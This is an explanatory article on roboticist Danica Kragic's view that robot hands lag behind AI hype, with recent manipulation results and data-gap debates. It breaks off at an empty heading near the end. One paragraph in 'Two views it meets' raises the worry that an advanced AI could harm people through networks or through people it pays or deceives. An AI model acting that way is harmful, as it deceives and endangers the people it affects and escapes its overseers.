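# Danica Kragic on the gap between AI hype and what robots can do

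## Who Danica Kragic is and what she argues

Danica Kragic (born 1971), who also publishes as Danica Kragic Jensfelt, is a professor of computer science at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She works on robot grasping, which involves getting a machine to find an object with its cameras, take hold of it and do something useful with it. She also often speaks publicly about artificial intelligence (AI), and since at least 2015 she has cited the variety of ordinary homes as a main reason so few robots work in them. The AI systems behind ChatGPT, which became widely used after 2022, have raised expectations of robots too, and her remarks offer one specialist's view of how far robots can meet them.

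### Career

Kragic comes from Rijeka in Croatia, where she took a degree in mechanical engineering in 1995. She had done no robotics research when she answered an advertisement for doctoral positions at KTH's new Centre for Autonomous Systems, as she recalled in January 2015 in *Oral-History: Danica Kragic*, from the History Center of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The centre took on eight to ten doctoral students at once, and she was the only woman. The first robot her group bought was a bulky industrial arm that arrived without a gripper, so the students built a sort of paddle in the workshop to pick things up.

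She finished her doctorate on robot vision in 2001. It was about getting a robot to recognise an object in a camera image and use that image to grasp it. Several of her early papers are about visual servoing, a method of using camera images to steer a robot arm. The robot compares where its hand is with where it should be, moves a little, then checks again and corrects. She spent six or seven months of her final doctoral year at Columbia University, working on grasping, and in 2003 she went to Johns Hopkins University to work on dividing surgical tasks into steps that a person and a machine could share. She explained this kind of division with the example of opening a door. The robot has to find the door, drive up to it, find the handle and guide its hand there, and it can't open the door if any of these steps fails.

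Kragic has been a full professor and director of the Centre for Autonomous Systems since 2008, according to her curriculum vitae at KTH (2017). That year she also began coordinating GRASP, a four-year European project with a budget of roughly eight million euros. Its engineers worked with a psychologist who studied how people coordinate eyes and hands, and with Otto Bock, a maker of artificial limbs, to find out which fingers matter in everyday tasks and apply the findings to robot and prosthetic hands. Her group later studied touch, including how many times a robot must touch an object to know its shape and whether it can feel how much milk is left in a carton. In 2015 she said her group was still working on basically the problems of 1997, but with far faster computers and cheaper sensors.

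Danica Kragic heads KTH's division of Robotics, Perception and Learning, according to *Danica Kragic Jensfelt*, her staff page at Digital Futures, a research centre at the university. The IEEE made her a Fellow in 2016 for her work on vision and object manipulation. KTH's *Publications by Danica Kragic Jensfelt* lists work on visual servoing, surveys of grasping, research on handling cloth and, more recently, machine models of smell.

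Her best-known title, AI Swede of the Year, comes from the trade association of Sweden's technology companies. The award goes to the person who has done most for the development and visibility of Swedish AI, according to TechSverige's *Danica Kragic Jensfelt is AI Swede of the Year* (2021), and the association praised her for leading and mobilising people around the country's largest AI initiatives. It is therefore an award for organising and advocacy at least as much as for research. Kragic also saw it that way, describing the prize in an early 2022 interview, Yachts Croatia's *Danica Kragić Jensfelt*, as a commission to spend a year educating the public about her field.

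### Roles and interests

Much of that organising took place in WASP, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program. WASP is the largest single research programme in Sweden, according to KTH's *Danica Kragic Jensfelt is one of Sweden's most powerful women in industry* (2018), and the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation funds it. Around 2018 a donor added a billion Swedish kronor to a national AI programme, evidently WASP, and Kragic had the job of distributing the money to research projects, she told the company magazine SKF Evolution in *Danica Kragic is on a mission to create ethical robots*. A 2022 speaker biography, Brilliant Minds' *Danica Kragic*, lists her as co-director of the programme.

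Sources differ on her present role in WASP. KTH's *Humanoid robots of the future in the service of humans* (2025) describes her as responsible for WASP's work on machine learning. But according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Amy Loutfi has been programme director since January 2025, and WASP's *Board of Directors* lists Kragic as an ordinary board member, which is the safer description today.

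She also sits on the boards of the defence company Saab and the clothing company H&M. Saab's shareholders re-elected her on 1 April 2026 (Saab, 2026), and H&M's did so on 5 May (H&M Group, *Information from the 2026 AGM of H & M Hennes & Mauritz*, 2026). The fee for an ordinary member is SEK 890,000 at Saab and SEK 900,000 at H&M. In 2016 she joined the board of FAM, which manages assets for the Wallenberg foundations. She was still a member in 2022, but it is unclear whether she is now.

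These ties overlap. The Wallenberg foundation has paid for part of her research as well as for WASP, and Marcus Wallenberg chairs Saab. In *Robots interacting with people*, an undated profile of Kragic for the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Sara Nilsson reported that the group was looking for partners who handle soft objects, including companies that receive bags of used clothes for resale. H&M's brands include Sellpy, which resells second-hand clothes. The profile names no company, though, and nothing in it suggests that Kragic has H&M in mind.

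In April 2025 KTH announced on its donor pages that Kragic wanted to set up a world-leading laboratory for humanoid robots, a field in which, according to the university, Sweden had no established research. Raising money for the laboratory gives her a reason to present humanoid robots as promising, but her life's work is an unsolved problem, which also gives her a reason to stress that it is unsolved. Her doubts about present robots deserve a little extra weight because they make the robots look less promising, but only a little, since they are also an argument for more research.

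Kragic also has a personal reason. Her son has a disability and needs help at home day and night, and she told Nilsson that this lets her see the value of such machines.

### The terms, in one kitchen

Around 2017, Kragic gave IEEE Spectrum an example that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A robot cooking a stew cannot find the ladle, so it has to work out that it can stir with a spoon but not with a pen.

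Stirring the stew is *manipulation*, which means grasping, moving and changing objects with a hand or gripper. *Dexterity* is the ability to handle varied objects finely and adaptively, including moving them within the hand. A cook shows dexterity when she picks up a peeler by the wrong end and turns it round in her fingers without putting it down.

The kitchen is an *unstructured environment*, a place that nobody has arranged for robots and where objects and people vary unpredictably. The ladle might be in the dishwasher, or there might be a toy on the floor. On a car assembly line, the same part is in the same place every time. A *humanoid robot* has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and two legs. Its appeal for a household is that it could in principle carry the stew up the same stairs and through the same doors that people use.

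A *large language model*, like the ones behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It can write a recipe for a stew without onions in seconds, but a person still has to cook the stew.

### Her position

Kragic's position, pieced together from scattered remarks, is that machines that handle text and images well cannot necessarily handle the physical world, and that useful home robots are worth building but hard to build. The clearest statement of the contrast between text and the physical world comes from KTH rather than Kragic. In an appeal for her laboratory, the university writes that AI already automates cognitive tasks such as analysing data and writing, whereas a robot must also interpret and act in physical surroundings, often among people, which makes the problem more complex. Kragic herself told Nilsson that it is a challenge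 to automate work in "non-repetitive environments", because "no two stalks of broccoli are identical" and a robot cannot know what is in a bag of clothes before opening it. Her ultimate goal, in Nilsson's summary, is nonetheless a robot that can do advanced tasks at home. When Yachts Croatia asked her in 2022 whether robots would replace the skipper of a boat, she answered that anyone who could build a robot able to change a 15-year-old's nappies could build a skipper too, though most people would probably consider the skipper's job harder.

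Kragic also acknowledges progress in robotics. In KTH's *Robots to be tested in the home* (2026), an article about a home-care project she helps lead, she credits generative AI with enabling robots to understand speech and interpret situations. How robots cope with homes and public spaces is an open question in the same article, eleven years after she raised it in her oral history.

Other roboticists use the word "hype" more freely than she does. Oliver Brock, a roboticist in Berlin, argued on German public radio and television that videos of robots dancing and fighting mislead viewers about what the machines can do, a point reflected in the title of Science of Intelligence's *Robots that dance, but can't pour juice*. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist who will lead a new Swedish robotics institute with KTH among its members, takes a middle position in Linköping University's *LiU leads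 cluster of excellence in robotics and AI* (2026). He expects robots to soon learn instead of following programs and to act in the physical world, and he wants Sweden to "distinguish the real technological shift from the hype". For now, in his view, robots are unreliable because they cannot detect their own errors.

### Two views it meets

Optimists about robots hold that scaling up AI will soon produce general-purpose robots. Language models improved greatly as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, without having to program each skill separately. Optimists expect that one large model trained on enough images, instructions and recorded movements will learn to cook and clean in much the same way that language models learned to translate. A Croatian roboticist expects everyone to have a humanoid at home within five to ten years, according to the headline of Večernji list's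 *Hrvatski robotičar*. Kragic's own group trains robots on data, so she need not deny that this works. The dispute is over whether more such training will be enough for robots to handle broccoli and bags of clothes, and how soon.

People who fear advanced AI itself raise a different objection, that it endangers humanity regardless of what robots can do. A system that can plan, write software and persuade could do harm without a robot body, through computer networks or through people it pays or deceives. If they are right, a robot's trouble with a bag of laundry is not reassuring. Kragic has doubted since 2013 that robots will turn on people, as Innovation Toronto reported, but that doubt does not address the harm software could do.

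### The public record

Kragic's public statements go back at least to January 2011, when she talked on a Swedish radio programme about what robots can and cannot do. KTH's notice of the broadcast, *CAS's director in the radio show "MorgonPasset i P3"* (2011), is one sentence long and contains none of her answers. The 2015 oral history is by far the fullest account in her own words, though most of it is about her career. That same year she gave a journal a video interview that touched on whether robots will become as intelligent as humans. Robohub's *Interview with Danica Kragic* lists the topics, but her answer is only in the video. A film by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation (2016) described the aim of creating robots that can perform tasks as complicated as those people can perform. Short magazine interviews followed in 2017 and 2018, and a long interview with Yachts Croatia in early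 2022.

From 2025 on, most of the material comes from KTH. It includes the laboratory appeal, the home-care article and *Voting rights are not for robots* (2026), a brief interview about robots and democracy in which Kragic presents robots as tools and asks for regulation. The statement closest to the subject is probably *Meet the Board* (2025), a video for ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers on whose board she sits. She discusses the future of robotics in the era of large language models, but ELLIS's written summary lists the topics and not her conclusions. Her undated slides, *AI and robotics*, are mostly headings, but they define AI as the engineering of computer systems in "both software and hardware".

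Kragic makes her case in most detail in her scientific papers, which include a 2019 review of robot manipulation in *Science*, written with Aude Billard, and a 2025 roadmap for AI in robotics, written with a larger group. These are the most careful statements with her name on them, but because she wrote them with others, a sentence in the roadmap is weaker evidence of her own views than a sentence she spoke in an interview.

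Apart from scientific papers, little that Kragic wrote or said in English dates from between early 2022 and April 2025, when language models changed the public conversation about AI. Any interviews she gave to Swedish newspapers or broadcasters in those years could change this account. Much of the other material comes from her employer or from a foundation that funds her, and neither has much reason to press her on weak points. The articles also mix her words with the writer's. The home-care article, for example, quotes her directly when she asks, "Is the technology ready for humans, and are humans ready for the technology?", but paraphrases her remark about unstructured homes. The flat statement in the democracy interview that she does not believe robots will take over is also in the words of the interviewer, Jill Klackenberg.

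## Why robot hands fall short of human hands

Kragic set out the technical side of her case most fully in a 2019 *Science* review written with Aude Billard, a roboticist at EPFL in Lausanne. *Trends and challenges in robot manipulation* opens with the example of a set of keys. A person can find them in a full bag within seconds, pick out the right one by feel and get it into the lock, even in a dark corridor. Because people do this without thinking, they tend to assume that it must be easy for a machine too.

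### The 2019 argument

Adults have forgotten how long it took them to learn to use their hands. Newborns grasp only by reflex. Children need about three years to control each finger separately, and about six more to touch objects as smoothly as adults do and plan a series of hand movements equally well. The skill is also hard to teach. A parent can show a child how to tie a shoelace but can't tell her how hard to pull, and anyone teaching a robot has the same difficulty.

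In 2019 most robots still picked things up with two parallel jaws, usually without sensors, which Billard and Kragic compared to using a thumb and forefinger that have gone numb. A hand closer to a human's has to fit motors, sensors and structure into a small space, and be light enough for the arm to lift along with whatever it is holding. Such hands usually have far fewer controllable joints than a human hand, and the thumb is especially hard to copy. Most robot hands were also made of stiff plastic and metal. If the robot slightly misjudges an object's position, a stiff finger may push the object away or crush it.

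Human skin senses pressure, sideways pull, stretch and temperature fast enough for a person to tighten her grip when something starts to slip. Robot hands typically had small force sensors only at the fingertips. These measure force accurately but can't easily show where the contact is. To shift an object within its hand, or to hold two objects at once, a robot needs to sense what is touching its palm and the sides of its fingers.

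Robots were also poor at combining what they saw with what they felt, so better sensors alone would not have been enough. They mostly used cameras while the hand approached an object and touch sensors once it arrived, whereas people switch constantly between sight and touch. Kragic's group had worked on this problem for years. *Interactive, Collaborative Robots* (2018), a paper by Kragic and her colleagues, described an experiment in which a robot estimated an object's shape from camera images, touched the parts where the estimate was most uncertain and corrected it as it went. A later system predicted whether a grasp was unstable and, if so, adjusted it. The same paper called the dexterity of robot hands "extremely limited", and Kragic and her colleagues expected full autonomy in unstructured environments to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

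Deformable objects, such as an onion being chopped, change shape as they are handled. The forces can change too, as when a bottle cap turns more easily the further it unscrews. A robot needs some model of these changes to plan for them. Robots can practise in simulators, but these were bad at modelling contact with soft materials, and Billard and Kragic doubted that realistic friction and deformation would come soon. Robots would therefore have to practise on real objects, which takes a long time and wears out the hardware.

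A firm grasp may still be wrong for the task. People hold a cup one way to drink from it and another way to put it in the dishwasher or pass it to someone. A robot therefore has to plan its grasp around what it will do with the cup.

The review did not conclude that robots need copies of human hands. A hand with two thumbs could unscrew a lid on its own, which no human hand can do. A simple gripper can also do more than its joints alone allow by pushing an object against a table or letting gravity turn it. Some of the best results of 2025 later came from simple grippers.

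### The milk carton

Billard and Kragic use the example of a robot fetching milk from a refrigerator to show how the senses work together. Until it touches the carton, the robot may not know how much milk is inside or how much the carton weighs. It needs to know the weight to choose a grip that holds the cardboard without crushing it.

The review gives no numbers, but the grip force is easy to estimate. If two fingers hold a carton by pressing on opposite sides, friction must support its weight, so each finger must press with at least the weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.5, a full one-litre carton needs about 10 newtons from each finger, and a quarter-full one needs less than 3. A robot will drop the full carton if it presses with only 3 newtons per finger, and may dent the quarter-full one if it always uses 10.

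Before the robot touches the carton, a camera locates it and a database of familiar objects can suggest its shape and material, so the robot knows how wide to open its hand and has a first estimate of how hard to squeeze. Sensors in the joints track the position of its arm. The camera can't measure how heavy the carton is, where the weight sits or how far the sides give, so the robot relies on touch and force sensors for this once its fingers make contact. Sound can help identify the contents, because milk and yoghurt sound different when shaken.

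### Rice, cloth and broccoli

The same difficulties appear in Sara Nilsson's profile of Kragic for the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, which was online by September 2025. In the laboratory at KTH, Nilsson saw a robot learning to spoon rice from a pan onto a plate, with a camera to guide the spoon. The group teaches such tasks through *learning from demonstration*, training a robot on examples of a person performing them. A researcher either moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while sensors record position and force, or puts on virtual reality glasses and moves a simulated arm with hand controls.

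Another robot was learning to fold laundry. It first has to smooth out the cloth, and how it should then fold it depends on the purpose, because one person wants the smallest possible bundle and another wants no creases. For the companies she hopes to work with, Kragic imagines robots that open bags of used clothes, check what is inside, dress a mannequin and photograph it, or that pack vegetables and sushi into boxes. A car factory can give its robot an exact model of each part, but nobody can do that for a vegetable like the broccoli Kragic mentions.

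Nilsson reported no success rates, so her profile is evidence of what the group is attempting but not much evidence of how reliably its robots succeed.

But Kragic was optimistic about the method. "We can now train robots instead of programming them," she told Nilsson, adding that robots sometimes find solutions no person would have thought of. In an earlier profile for the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, she had used a robot learning to serve coffee to explain why programming is so hard. A lot happens between the empty cup and the full one, and it can happen "in an infinite number of ways". The 2019 review was more cautious about learning, which it said "cannot be the answer to every problem in robotics", partly because trial and error is tedious and can damage the robot. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis has shifted from the limits of learning to its promise. According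 to KTH, one of her current projects uses generative AI to automate what people do with their hands and arms.

### Dishes, shirts and potatoes

Billard and Kragic wrote in 2019 that "no robots can easily hand-wash dishes, button a shirt, or peel a potato".

A video of a robot doing one of these things once shows that it is possible, but not that the robot could do it again with another pan or in another kitchen. Raphael Memmesheimer, whose team has won the household-robot contest RoboCup@Home five times, said in Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* (2026) that researchers commonly tune a system on their own data and show it working in a single video. In the contest, he said, a robot has to work by itself in a model apartment. His team gets two days to prepare the robot for rooms it has never seen and as many as 50 unfamiliar objects. Routine use is harder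 still, because the robot has to keep working for months without an engineer nearby.

Robots have washed at least one kind of dish. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged his colleagues to get robots to do fifteen chores, including scrubbing a greasy pan in a sink with a sponge. By December a robot had scrubbed the pan, according to *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) by Physical Intelligence, the company that trained it. The company took a general model that turns images and instructions into robot movements and trained it further on each chore, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average across the chores they tried, but the company gave no separate figure for the pan.

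It also did not claim that the robot could wash pans in a kitchen it had not trained in, as Rivière and Denain (2026) pointed out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The report also describes a humanoid robot from the company Figure that loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, only about 40% slower than a person. However, the robot did not load the knives and forks, and it was not shown doing this work in a new kitchen. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain still put kitchen cleaning in the category "significant limits in lab". Robots had thus been shown washing dishes by hand, but without a measured success rate on unfamiliar dishes.

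Robots have done less well with shirts. Holson's hardest laundry task was to take an unbuttoned dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, turn the sleeve right side out, hang the shirt up and fasten at least one button. He expected it to take three to ten years, partly because "buttons are really hard". Physical Intelligence did not attempt the task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Rivière and Denain found that the company's robots can fold shirts, but only if the shirts are already buttoned. No robot in these results fastened a button, so this task has the weakest record of any item on the 2019 list.

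*How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley, learned to peel with an ordinary knife. A person steered the arm through 50 to 200 strokes while cameras and a force sensor recorded them, and the robot learned to imitate the strokes. An expert then rated the peels for thickness and overall quality, and a second round of training favoured the movements that had produced highly rated peels. The robot succeeded in all ten of its potato trials, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence. The potato-trained robot also peeled daikon radish, which it had never practised on, in eight trials out of ten.

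But it failed on cucumber. The researchers had also made the task easier by fixing the knife to the end of the arm with a special mount, so the robot had no hand and never had to hold the knife. A trial ended once the robot had peeled one full side. Other researchers have begun to test tasks closer to what a cook does. One task in *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) requires a robot hand to hold a peeler and run it over a radish. In the cooking demonstrations Rivière and Denain reviewed, the most capable robots worked with ingredients that people had already peeled and cut.

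On a generous reading, robots can now handle the potato and are starting to handle the dishes. But the claim included the word "easily", and with that word it still held in early 2026, since there was no sign of robots routinely doing any of the three tasks.

Robots have improved faster at folding clothes, which the review named among its long-term goals. By early 2026, a robot from DYNA Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a quality acceptance rate of 99%, according to Rivière and Denain. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robot could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. So soft materials are not a barrier in themselves. But towels are all much alike, and Kragic chose the example of a bag of used clothes because its contents vary.

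### Hands and touch today

The results from Physical Intelligence count against one part of the 2019 argument, because the company's robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require them. A camera on the robot's wrist turned out to be enough. Its images show the rubber fingertips bending and the bread giving way under the knife, and the model infers the force from that. Billard and Kragic had mentioned that robots could infer forces from images, but they gave far more weight to artificial skin. Holson was impressed enough to cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but he warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

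Peeling, however, seems to go better when a robot has information about force. In *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025), a two-armed robot given ten demonstrations succeeded in peeling a cucumber in three of five attempts with this information and in none of five without it. Lin and colleagues also got better peels with a force sensor. These small experiments suggest that cameras are enough for some tasks but not for others. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of research up to early November 2026, Pei (2026) likewise concludes that nobody has shown touch to be necessary for every task.

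Touch sensors themselves have improved a great deal. Xiaomi's newest hand has 1,500 sensing points, and one experimental fingertip, Digit 360, has more than eight million and can also detect vibration, heat and odour. Researchers have covered 70% of another hand's surface with fine sensors, and in 600 real trials it did significantly better with touch than without. Robots also combine the senses better than they did in 2019. NeuralFeels uses vision and touch to track an object in a robot's hand, and when the fingers hide most of the object, it tracks up to 94% better than with vision alone.

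It is less clear how much sensing a hand needs. One team cut the sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Sensors also differ so much from hand to hand that a skill learned with one kind often transfers poorly to another. The review's doubts about simulation have held up fairly well for touch. A hand that learned to grasp by touch alone, largely in simulation, succeeded only 27% of the time on 20 real objects.

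In-hand manipulation, moving an object within the hand that holds it, has advanced further than readers of Billard and Kragic's review might have expected. The review gave two examples of how hard it is, twirling a pen and getting a key ready for a lock, and robots have since done both. Pei reports that one robot hand learned to spin more than ten pen-like objects after practice in simulation and fewer than 50 real examples. Another rotated dozens of real objects using only the sensors in its joints, although it had trained on only simulated cylinders. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key round in its grippers without putting it down and then opened a lock. It was about five times slower than a person, and Rivière and Denain suspected that it had trained on those particular locks. Pei considers turning objects in the hand mature in the laboratory but sees little direct demand for it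 in industry.

Robot hands have also become much cheaper. The Shadow hand, long a standard in research, costs more than $100,000, while in 2026 the Chinese company Unitree sold a hand with 22 independently driven joints for about $6,500. Cheap hands can now form all 33 grasps in a standard list of human grasp types. That is a weak test, since one hand that passes it averages a peak fingertip force of 2.14 newtons, far below the 10 newtons each finger needed for the full milk carton. The thumb joint remains the hardest to build. Researchers still disagree about whether a hand should look human, and a review of 125 papers found that a human-like design had no benefit for in-hand manipulation.

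Pei considers durability the more urgent problem. Firms that install robots report that some popular hands break after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. Manufacturers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, which would last one to two months in a warehouse, where a robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. Pei cautions, however, that the ratings are a poor guide to how the hands perform under real loads.

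General skill with such hands is still rare. HandsOn, released in October 2026, is a set of simulated tasks for robot hands. A leading general-purpose AI model without extra training succeeded in 5.2% of the tasks that came with demonstrations and 1.9% of those that tested whether skills carry over. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robot hands had five minutes for each of eight tasks, including picking up beans with tweezers, connecting cables and weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram. Teams could let the robot work alone or have a person steer it remotely. The organisers counted autonomous runs double, but teams found it much harder to qualify with them.

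## What language models have changed for robots

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, raised hopes for robots too. The fullest response Kragic co-authored is Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues' *A Roadmap for AI in Robotics*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025. According to the manuscript, *Which AI for robotics?*, Aude Billard led the writing and the other ten authors, including Kragic, contributed to it. The manuscript does not show which arguments came from Kragic.

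### The 2025 roadmap

Computers long failed to master the board game Go because it has so many possible positions. Then programs based on deep learning played billions of games against themselves and became far better than any human player. Billard and colleagues think it is misleading, though tempting, to expect the same of robots. A Go program can lose any number of games without breaking anything. A robot faces many more possible situations, its training data is hard to get, and "safety and reliability are non-negotiable".

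The shortage of data is the group's most concrete objection. Developers of language models could download text and images from the internet, but nobody has a comparable store of the movements robots make and the forces they apply. Letting robots build one by trial and error would destroy too many of them. Researchers have had some success pooling data from different kinds of robot. A model trained on one such pool learned a task better than a model trained only on data for that task. Companies can also hire people to demonstrate tasks in large numbers, though the group doubts that this could cover everything people do at home.

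Simulation helps more with some skills than with others. Legged robots have learned to walk in simulators, which have become much more accurate. But robots often do worse when they use skills learned in simulation in the physical world, a problem known as the *sim-to-real gap*. Simulators are especially unreliable at modeling contact forces and soft surfaces, as Billard and Kragic pointed out in 2019.

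The group also worries that a robot could injure someone by failing as unpredictably as language models do when they sometimes make things up. Billard and colleagues expect no regulator to approve robots for work near people unless their makers can predict what the robots will do and explain and correct the robots' failures. They considered this "currently not feasible with model-free deep learning", which learns from data without any built-in description of the robot or its surroundings.

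They therefore want to combine learning with established control methods, in which engineers describe a robot's motion with equations and can sometimes prove that it will remain stable. One way is to penalise a learning system during training whenever it breaks a stability condition. Another is to have a trained network propose a grasp and a physics-based method refine it, which takes much less computing time than using the physics-based method alone.

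The roadmap gives a more hopeful view of autonomy than Kragic's 2018 paper. It describes large-scale use of AI and robots as "possibly foreseeable in the next decade", but adds that robots would have to keep learning for as long as they are in use, because no initial training could prepare them for everything. At present, even fitting a new gripper can make a robot's old skills useless.

### From images to movement

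Language models first helped robots with planning. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes SayCan, a system Google researchers presented in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release. SayCan used a language model to divide a job into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot had to find a rag and then go to the spill. The model could infer that a placemat would make a poor rag, but it could not move the robot's arm, so other software did that.

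A *vision-language-action model* turns images and instructions into robot movements. Google built the first, RT-2, in 2023 from a language model that could already interpret images. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and answer by predicting one token after another. The researchers wrote robot movements as tokens too, and trained the model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the banana", the model predicted a short string of numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. The robot made that movement, the camera took another image, and the model predicted the next movement.

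This lets a robot use what the model learned from the internet. It may recognise a banana that appears in none of its demonstrations because the model was trained on photographs of bananas. But photographs and text contain very little information about how hard to squeeze one. RT-2's output also specified where the gripper should go but not how hard it should press.

The largest version of RT-2 was also slow. It ran on four chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. A glass that slips from a gripper falls about half a metre in a third of a second, so the robot would have no time to react. Later models are faster, but Billard and colleagues still expected three problems to occupy researchers for several years: finding enough suitable data, turning what the robot sees into the right movement, and getting the robot to predict the results of its actions. A laboratory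 robot that pours chemicals, for example, has to predict what will happen when it mixes an acid with a base.

### What Kragic granted in 2026

By May 2026, Kragic was ready to try robots in a homelike setting. KTH had just launched SAInt, a home-care project she helps lead, which studies how humanoid robots could help older people and people with disabilities in daily life. The university paraphrased her as saying that such tests had become possible because generative AI had improved robots' understanding of speech and situations, and because robots had become better at moving and working in places where people live.

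Kragic's reasons include mobility and understanding, but she did not claim that robots had become good at using their hands. The project's goals are also more modest than what optimists promise. "We don't want the robots to do everything, just what is necessary," she said. A robot that could not peel a potato might still be worth having if it could fetch a dropped phone and call for help.

No one yet knew how useful humanoid robots would be in practice. The researchers planned to start in a simulated home in KTH's laboratory and hoped to move to real surroundings later. They are mainly interested in older people who have difficulty moving, people with cognitive impairments and people with autism. Kragic's colleague Noémie Jaquier is studying how robots can act safely close to people, which is a condition for using them, according to the roadmap.

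### The case for scale

Chelsea Finn of Stanford, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company whose robot scrubbed the greasy pan, is among the researchers who expect scale to produce general-purpose robots. She told the US broadcaster NPR in Brumfiel's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) that she thinks a system trained to do many things will turn out better than one trained to do a single thing very well.

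Her view has some historical support. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods using more data and computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built on human expertise. Language was one of the fields where this happened.

A vision-language-action model has already learned a good deal about objects and instructions before its robot training begins, so advocates of scale don't need to assume that robots will learn everything from robot data. At Stanford, people taught a robot a new task by steering it through the movements 50 or 100 times. Pooled data can help one robot learn from another's experience, and Finn expects robots to gather more data by practising on their own. If robots become good enough to sell, every robot in use could add more.

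Finn acknowledged that collecting the data was "really hard" and that the technology had a long way to go. Other researchers doubted that more data would be enough. Matthew Johnson-Roberson of Carnegie Mellon University argued that predicting the next word is a much simpler problem than moving through space and time, and that neural networks may need a better way to represent movement.

### The 100,000-year data gap

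Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that scale will eventually produce general-purpose robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he asks when that will happen. Goldberg co-wrote the roadmap with ten others, so his agreement with it is not independent support.

Goldberg's estimate starts with the roughly 100,000 years a person would need to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. That is plausible for text alone, since someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would get through about 13 trillion words in that time, roughly the amount used to train a large language model in 2024. Robots need recordings that combine video with the commands sent to their motors. In August 2025 the largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which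 people had gathered in just under a year, so collecting 100,000 years of data at that rate would take about 100,000 years.

The calculation shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor forecast because the rate of data collection can rise. Ten thousand robots would collect 100,000 years of data in ten years if they recorded day and night, or in thirty if they worked eight hours a day. Expense is the bigger obstacle, because most of this data comes from people steering robots by remote control. "Every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data," Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

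It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models do. Goldberg expects them to need more. He explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours that a sentence is a string of words chosen from about 20,000, while a hand has about 20 independent ways to move. If each of those had only ten settings, the hand could take 10^20 postures at any moment. But most of these postures are useless, just as most strings of words are nonsense, so a model would not have to learn them all. The Stanford robot's 50 to 100 demonstrations also suggest that a trained model can learn a simple new task from little data, but they do not suggest that it will then be able to do the task in every kitchen.

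Goldberg doubts that the obvious shortcuts will work. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers is very hard to recover from a flat image. Simulated data works well for flying and walking, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs, then let them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a financial interest in this approach, and he admitted to Brumfiel that the company's robot could not handle a pile of clothes.

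In September 2026, Goldberg put the total robot data at 10 to 100 years, in Scallan's *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (2026). His earlier figure was for the largest single collection, so the two can't be compared directly. The total was still at least a thousand times smaller than the data available for language models.

### A car factory

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the model took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, a report for a Chinese financial newspaper. A separate Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini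 Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands.

The result is good evidence that such a model can do useful work on a real production line. The robot's maker said a few weeks of additional training had improved performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. But the brackets are rigid and the factory knows exactly which ones to expect, so the trial did not test soft materials, unfamiliar objects or the disorder of a home. The companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. At this success rate, a robot that attempted the job 500 times in a shift would fail about 20 times, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

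Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, with mixed results. The success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). For moving a hanging mug to a table, it rose from 29% to 75%. The robot could also now sweep rubbish into a dustpan, which it never did with the earlier model, but it succeeded only 52% of the time, which is too unreliable for most households.

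### A language model in a simulated body

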